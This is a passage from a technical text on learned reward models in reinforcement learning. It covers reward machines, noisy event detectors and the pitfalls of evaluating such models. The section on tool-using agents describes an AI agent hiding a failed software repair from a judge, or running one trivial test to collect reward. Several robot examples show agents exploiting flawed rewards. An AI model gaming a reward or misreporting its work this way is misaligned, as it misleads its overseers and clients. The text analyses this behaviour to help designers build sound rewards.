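new frequency proportional to old frequency × exp(reward/β)

An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, even if it scores no higher than success. For example, opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, while most other failures score low, so it can become more common by replacing them.

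The formula also applies to the edge of the key zone. Suppose an untrained agent reaches the treasure through the middle of the zone in 20 per cent of episodes, along the edge in 10 per cent, and not at all in the rest. With β = 8 and predicted rewards of 8, 8 and 0, these shares become 36, 18 and 46 per cent. With the true average rewards of 8, 1 and 0, they become 40, 8 and 52 per cent. The mistaken model makes the useful trips through the middle more common, which could reassure the designer, but it also nearly doubles the share of useless trips along the edge.

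The drawer failure has a different cause from the edge failure. The frames show which drawer moved, but Robometer scores them incorrectly, so another sensor or a longer memory would not fix it. Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by scoring each episode on redrawn frames, in which every object that the instruction didn't name stayed in its original position. Opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9. The method needs no new labels, but it does need a simulator that can redraw the scene.

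*RoboReward* (2026) reports that more accurate reward models improved robot learning in simulation and on real robots. It leaves longer tasks with several stages to future work, and the order of events is most likely to matter in those tasks.

### Agents that use tools

The same design question arises when language-model agents run commands, search files or call other programs. If an agent has to repair software and a human or automated judge reads its final message but not its tool calls, the agent can earn a good rating by hiding a failure, as in the CUDA example.

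If the client only wants software that works, the judge is missing information about the software's present state. The designer should run the client's tests on the final files and give the judge the results. Showing the judge the tool calls instead risks the first mistake. In past recordings, agents that ran tests before answering usually delivered working software, so a judge trained on those recordings may reward running tests. An agent can then earn the reward by writing and running one trivial test, much as the robot did by brushing the edge of the zone.

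The client may also have told the agent to ask before deleting anything. The final files can be identical whether or not it asked, so the judge can't tell from them and needs the tool calls and messages in the order they occurred. The agent needs a record too, because without one it can't determine whether it already has permission.

A judge who scores both the result and the process has to combine the two scores. If working software earns 7 points, asking permission before deleting files earns 3, and the judge adds them, an agent that deletes files without permission can still earn 7, and one that asks but repairs nothing earns 3. If the client requires both conditions, the judge should give points only when both are met.

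### When order matters and the events are uncertain

A reward model may need both sensors and memory. If a labeler wants the robot to hold the key and to have fetched it itself, the model needs a sensor for the gripper's contents and a memory of the visit. An unreliable visit detector makes this harder. If it gives a false alarm at 1 per cent of steps, the machine for reading B has a 63 per cent chance of wrongly entering "visited" at some point in 100 steps, and it cannot leave that state.

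In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat the reward machine's node as another hidden variable. They prove that the task is equivalent to a POMDP whose states are pairs of an environment state and a node. The agent should therefore act on a belief about the node, given everything it has observed. They compare three ways of estimating that belief.

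In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from fool's gold. In another, a car with only a forward-facing camera loses points if it runs a red light. In the third, a cleaning robot must make sure three kitchen chores are done, each of which is already done with probability 1/3.

| Method | Gold mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
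| Treat the likelier reading as certain | Digs up fool's gold and leaves for the depot | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Does the chores |
| Update a belief as if readings were independent | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Waits for green | Stays outside the kitchen |
| Predict the belief from the whole history | Digs in several places | Waits for green | Does the chores |

The car reverses through the junction because its camera can't see the light when the car is facing away from it. The light is red less than half the time, so the first method records no violation. The kitchen robot fails because the second method counts every step outside the door as new evidence. After ten steps, the method puts the probability that a given chore is done at 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98 per cent, although the robot has learned nothing.

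The same arithmetic was correct for the gripper, where a second visit raised the belief in holding the key from 0.8 to 0.96, because that visit was a new attempt with its own chance of success. Digging again in the same spot, or checking the same fact with the same sensor, is not a new attempt in this sense. The second method also can't undo a belief that an event has happened, even if a later observation proves that it hasn't, because the machine has no transition back.

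The third method did well in all three tasks, but it needs information that labels rarely supply. In the traffic and kitchen tasks, Li and colleagues trained the belief estimator on 2,000 episodes marked with the machine's true node at every step, and the agent received true rewards throughout training. They add that some transitions may be too rare in real data for the estimator to learn.

The reward can also be uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) presents a method for learning reward machines from noisy rewards. If the gripper is unreliable, a random reward in the node "visited" could reproduce the average of 8. But failed pickups would then be treated as noise, and an agent trained on this reward would have the same incentive to brush the edge.

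In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) learn the reward machine itself from uncertain events. Even a good detector can leave much doubt about a rare event. If a coffee machine occupies 2 of 108 squares and its detector is right 99 per cent of the time, a detection has only a 65 per cent chance of being correct. The method samples several event sequences that could have produced each recording. It then searches for a small reward machine that explains as many of the episodes' outcomes as possible, and it can leave unlikely sequences unexplained. Like any search for a small machine, it may omit a step that the environment already enforces.

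The method assumes that the agent receives an error-free signal of whether each episode succeeded, failed or remained unfinished, which is closer to having a labeler who judges whole episodes correctly than to having a reward at every step. On three office errands, the method nearly matched a handwritten machine in most conditions, while a method that ignored the noise did much worse once the detectors were unreliable. An agent with a recurrent network and no machine never solved the errands reliably, though it eventually learned one task in a second environment.

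Parac and colleagues update the belief as if readings were independent. In one of their examples, an agent's belief that it has coffee rises from 65 to 96 per cent after two more readings taken while standing still. They report little practical harm from this, unlike in the case of the kitchen robot. The harm probably depends on whether an agent can benefit from repeating the same reading.

Long sequences were a bigger problem. When detections were right 80 per cent of the time, the agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance slipped at four and collapsed at five. If each required event has an 80 per cent chance of being read correctly, only about a third of successful five-stage episodes have all five events right, so the method has few clean examples to learn the order from.

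## What goes wrong in evaluation

Researchers usually test a reward model on labels they held back from training. In the key example, if the gripper never fails, a per-step model has a mean squared error of 6.25 on these labels and a recurrent model has an error of 0. These errors are the same whether the labeler rewards the key or the visit. The gap shows that the labels depend on something missing from a single logged step. It is not evidence that people's preferences are non-Markovian, because it is just as large on reading A, where the objective is Markovian.

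With comparisons, the worse model can even have higher accuracy on held-out labels. The labeler who saw inside the chest preferred it to the coin only 40 per cent of the time, although the chest was worth more on average. A model that correctly ranks the chest higher therefore matches 40 per cent of her choices between the two, while a model that ranks the coin higher matches 60 per cent.

### Five tasks with known hidden variables

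The 2022 experiments by Early and colleagues are a useful test case because a program computed every label, so the hidden variables are known exactly. Two of the five tasks, Key and Timer, appeared earlier. In Moving, the treasure zone slides left and right at a constant speed, and the robot earns 1 point for each step inside it. In Charger, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to a charge that can reach 1, and each step in the treasure zone earns the current charge. Lunar Lander adapts a standard spacecraft simulation. The lander earns points for resting on a pad, then, after 50 steps there, for taking off and hovering.

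| Task | Hidden variable | What it would be in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Steps since the start | A change in the room, or a wish that the robot wait |
| Moving | Position and direction of the treasure | State of the environment |
| Key | Whether the robot has entered the key zone | A key in the gripper, or the visit itself |
| Charger | Charge collected so far | A battery level, or credit for time spent in the zone |
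| Lunar Lander | Steps spent on the pad, up to 50 | Progress through an ordered task |

The Moving task is the clearest case of hidden state. If the log included the treasure's position, which a camera could record, a per-step reward would be enough. Lunar Lander is the clearest case of an objective that depends on the order of events. Two landers can hover at the same height, speed and angle, but only the one that has already landed earns points for hovering.

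According to Early and colleagues' appendix, all five variables start at a fixed value and change by a fixed rule that uses only the logged step. The log therefore determines every rating, and none of the variables affects how the robot or lander moves. The two readings are equivalent under these conditions, so no result on these tasks could show which is right.

The experiment compared a per-step model with the three LSTMs mentioned earlier. One LSTM predicts the return from its final memory, and the other two output a reward at each step. The third LSTM combines its memory with the features of the current step, so the memory only has to hold information about the past. The published mean squared errors are below.

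| Error on | Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Per-step | 130.8 | 22.2 | 7.76 | 7.78 | 2.30 |
| Returns | LSTM, final memory | 3.15 | 13.0 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Returns | LSTM, step rewards | 7.31 | 11.1 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.22 |
| Returns | LSTM, memory and current step | 0.605 | 5.31 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |
| Step rewards | Per-step | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.48 |
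| Step rewards | LSTM, final memory | 101.8 | 3.03 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Step rewards | LSTM, step rewards | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.34 |
| Step rewards | LSTM, memory and current step | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.37 |

(The last column uses returns divided by 100, and its step-reward errors are in units of 0.00001.)

Every LSTM predicts returns better than the per-step model on every task, including Moving, the clearest case of hidden state, and Lunar Lander, the clearest case of order.

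Accurate returns don't guarantee accurate rewards either. On Timer, the LSTM that outputs step rewards cut the return error from 130.8 to 7.31, but its individual rewards were slightly less accurate than the per-step model's. On Lunar Lander, the final-memory LSTM had the lowest return error, but agents trained with it almost never earned anything for hovering, while those trained with the third LSTM earned about 200 points for it at their peak. Each agent also received its reward model's memory, so the comparison doesn't show whether bad rewards or a bad memory caused the failure. The rewards are a likely cause, because the final-memory model's error on step rewards was 16 times the third LSTM's.

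Plots of the learned memory can't show whether the network had learned to represent a key. For Key, the third LSTM stored two numbers that formed separate clusters for robots with and without the key, but the plot would look the same if the clusters were labelled "visited" and "not visited".

### Labels from people

A program labelled all of these recordings. Early and colleagues list three ways people's labels would differ from the program's. People usually give comparisons or coarse ratings instead of exact totals, they can label only a small share of the recordings, and they make mistakes. The researchers tested only the effect of mistakes, by swapping labels between recordings. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30 per cent of the labels before the third LSTM did as badly as the per-step model with correct labels.

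Shuffling labels doesn't imitate a labeler who reacts to hidden state. In the key example, shuffling a fifth of the labels among themselves makes the lowest possible squared error 12.75 for trips from the key zone to the treasure and 4.75 for every other kind of episode. With a gripper that fails a fifth of the time, the corresponding errors are 16 and 0, because the failures affect only trips from the key zone to the treasure.

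Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human comparisons, which they made themselves. Most datasets had between 100 and 500 comparisons, and two had 1,000. At each step, their model outputs a reward that can depend on the earlier steps and a weight that can depend on the whole clip. The weighted sum of rewards replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. To compare this model with a per-step model and an LSTM based on the design of Early and colleagues, they trained agents on each model's rewards and scored the agents on the benchmark's own measure.

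| Tasks | True reward | Per-step model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four maze datasets | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Four hopping and walking datasets | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Four robot-arm datasets | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The averages don't show that the LSTM did better than the per-step model on six of the twelve datasets and worse on the other six. The Preference Transformer beat the per-step model on ten, but it adds weights as well as memory, so its lead doesn't measure the value of memory alone.

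In a more informative control experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the human labels with choices by a program that summed the task's per-step rewards, so the labels were Markovian by construction. Agents trained with the Preference Transformer still performed well, and the team suspects that history helped the model produce rewards that were easier to learn from. A model with memory can therefore give good results even when the preferences don't depend on the past.

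The other two models did worse on some tasks with human labels than with the program's labels, which suggests that people respond to something the program ignores. In one maze example, people noticed which way the robot was heading. This need not reflect a preference about the past. A robot's heading can be part of its present state, and preferring a robot that heads for the goal fits the account by Knox and colleagues, in which people judge where a clip leads.

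The team also trained a one-legged robot to do a double backflip with 300 human labels, and an agent with a per-step reward failed to learn it. The labelers had decided in advance to reward the number of rotations. The result shows that a model with memory can learn such an objective from people, but it doesn't show how often people have such objectives.

Later studies with human labels had other aims. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected crowdsourced labels for 30 tasks, covering more than 15 million steps. Its software lets researchers write their own rule for choosing which recordings people see. A rule that paired recordings of robots reaching the same state by different routes would allow the matched-state test on a large scale. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found 50-step clips too short for judging behaviour, so its participants rated clips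 of up to 200 steps.

Evaluations still commonly use labels computed by programs. *RLAF* (2025) generates order-dependent preferences with an automaton, so the designer knows from the start that the objective is non-Markovian. A program that always prefers the higher return can also disagree with people for simpler reasons, such as when a high-scoring movement looks clumsy. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each segment's true return above its animation, and in some comparisons most of them still preferred the segment with the lower return.

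### Mistaking the error floor for a weak model

If pickups fail a fifth of the time, the ratings on reading A have a variance of 16. The error floor for a recurrent model is 4, so even the best such model explains only 75 per cent of that variance. Neither a larger network nor longer training can lower the floor, though a designer who expected 95 per cent might try either. A training error well below 4 would mean that the network had memorised individual labels.

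The error of 5.31 on Moving looks similar, but a better model could remove all of it. The log determines the treasure's position and the program makes no mistakes, so the lowest possible error is 0.

The test with identical logs also gives an estimate of the floor, equal to half the average squared difference between the paired ratings. For trips from the key zone to the treasure, 32 per cent of pairs have different ratings, with a squared difference of 100, so the estimate is half of 0.32 × 100, or 16. The estimate includes any label noise.

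A weak model's error can also be mistaken for the lowest error achievable. On Lunar Lander, some of Early and colleagues' LSTMs got stuck at a return error of about 2.1, close to the per-step model's 2.30, while others trained the same way improved rapidly after passing that point. Someone who had trained only one network, and had it get stuck, might have concluded that history hardly mattered. The published averages for this task include only the best five of ten networks, selected by their error on the true step rewards. With human labels, nobody knows those rewards, so a designer would have to select by return error instead.

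### Testing on the same collector and environment

Held-out recordings normally come from the same source as the training data. For the four navigation tasks, Early and colleagues let a robot move at random and kept 5,000 episodes per task, with quotas for different outcomes. In the Key task, the robot reached the treasure after visiting the key zone in half of the episodes, reached only the key zone in a quarter, and never entered the key zone in the remaining quarter. The last quota didn't distinguish direct trips to the treasure from aimless wandering, although direct trips best reveal the failures of a per-step model.

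They did test beyond these recordings by training agents on the learned rewards and scoring the agents with the original program. They also fed the models hand-written paths, such as paths on Charger that left the charging zone too early or too late. These tests change the policy but not the hidden rules.

A test on the collector's own data can be misleading, as the example of the operator who sees inside the gripper shows. The model trained on her trips has an error of 0 on her other trips, but an error of 0.2 × 100 = 20 on trips by an agent that always drives on. Error also rises when the gripper becomes less reliable. A model that predicts 8 has an error of 16 when pickups succeed 80 per cent of the time, and 34 when they succeed only half the time. On reading B, a model that predicts 10 has no error in any of these cases.

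*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses policy changes in language models. As the agent's behaviour moves away from the behaviour in the training data, the fitted reward parameters are no longer right for the new policy, even with unlimited data. The paper's method repeatedly retrains the reward model, giving more weight to old examples that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method can't correct for a new gripper, because it changes only how much each old recording counts.

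Reward predictions can be accurate for the current policy even when that policy is bad. The reward machine described earlier treats brushing the edge of the key zone the same as driving through the middle. If the agent always brushes the edge and the designer refits the machine to those trips, the machine assigns 1 to reaching the treasure, which is the correct average. But it also assigns 1 after trips through the middle, so the agent has no reason to change its route and still loses 6 per episode, even though every test on its own episodes looks good.

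Evaluations therefore need to report the trained agent's true reward as well as the model's accuracy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the true reward of the resulting policy as its standard for this reason. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports both for a language model that answers questions with known answers. On 25,600 answers produced during training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers. Even so, the better reward only partly translated into a better policy.

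### Blaming the reward model when the agent lacks memory

As in the lamp example, an agent without memory can fail even with a perfect reward. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents with different kinds of memory on rewards that came directly from the environment, so a faulty reward model could not explain any failure. In one task, the agent must find an invisible path and remember it after each misstep sends it back to the start. In another, it sees a cue near the start and must later use it to choose between two turnings. In a third, it must repeat a sequence of ten symbols in reverse.

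The experiments also included a bonus that rewards unfamiliar observations during training. The table lists success rates for an agent without memory, an LSTM, and GatedDeltaNet, another kind of memory network.

| Agent's memory | Path | Path, with bonus | Cue | Cue, with bonus | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0% | 35% | 50% | 0% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% | 50% | 98% | 91% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 76% | 97% | 33% |

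Without memory, the agent never does better than guessing on the cue task, and it fails the sequence and path tasks. But memory isn't always enough. The LSTM does well on the sequence task and badly on the path task, while GatedDeltaNet with the bonus does the opposite. The LSTM also guesses on the cue task until the bonus leads it to look for the cue.

The path task gives a reward only for reaching a visible goal. A reward model with no memory could predict that reward perfectly, so its accuracy would not show that the agent needs memory. Malegaonkar and colleagues also tested a version with a small penalty for stepping off the path. The best policy stayed the same, but without the bonus every agent's success rate fell to 0 because the agents stopped exploring. An agent trained on a learned reward may therefore do poorly because the reward is hard to learn from, even if the reward model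 has the right objective.

The designer can narrow down the cause by having the labeler rate the agent's own episodes. Suppose that on reading B an agent goes straight to the treasure. If the reward model predicts 10 and the labeler gives 0, the reward model is wrong. If both give 0, the designer should ask for ratings of episodes the agent avoided, since the model may predict too little reward for them, as it did for trips through the middle of the zone. If the model is right about those too, the problem is probably the agent's memory or training, and the designer can retrain the agent with the visit added to its inputs.

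Published comparisons also need a check that the agent could remember what the reward depended on. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained agents without memory on every reward model, including those with memory. If a reward depended on an event that the agent couldn't remember, the agent's score would understate the quality of the reward model.

### What an evaluation should report

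Suppose a recurrent model has learned from recordings in which robots drive through the middle of the key zone and pickups succeed 80 per cent of the time. It predicts 8 for a trip to the treasure under reading A and 10 under reading B. If the labeler makes no mistakes, the full results would look like this.

| Result to report | Measurement in the key example | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|---|
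| Label noise | Variance between repeated ratings of one recording | 0 | 0 |
| Error by history group | Squared error, key zone then treasure | 16 | 0 |
| Error by history group | Squared error, all other episodes | 0 | 0 |
| New policy | Squared error when robots brush the edge of the zone | 58 | 0 |
| New hidden dynamics | Squared error when the gripper fails half the time | 34 | 0 |
| Matched-state pairs | Rating gap between empty-handed arrivals with and without a visit | 0 | 10 |

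If only 1 per cent of test episodes go from the key zone to the treasure, an error of 16 on those episodes adds 0.16 to the overall average. The designer should define the history groups by logged events and their order before looking at the errors, and state how many recordings each group contains.

A change of policy or gripper also changes the floor, so the report should give the floor alongside the error. The error of 58 includes a floor of 9. The other 49 is avoidable and arises because the model predicts 8 for trips that now average 1. The error of 34 includes a floor of 25 and an avoidable 9. For the new policy, the report should also give the average rating of the trained agent's episodes.

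The matched pairs test the reward model as well as the labeler. On reading A, the model predicts a gap of 8 between the two robots, but the labeler gives none. Ordinary recordings can't reveal this error because the log doesn't record the gripper.

A designer needs only some repeated labels to measure label noise, and can break down existing results to measure errors by group. The other measurements need new recordings. A designer who can't make these recordings should say that the reported accuracy applies only to the policy and environment that produced the data.
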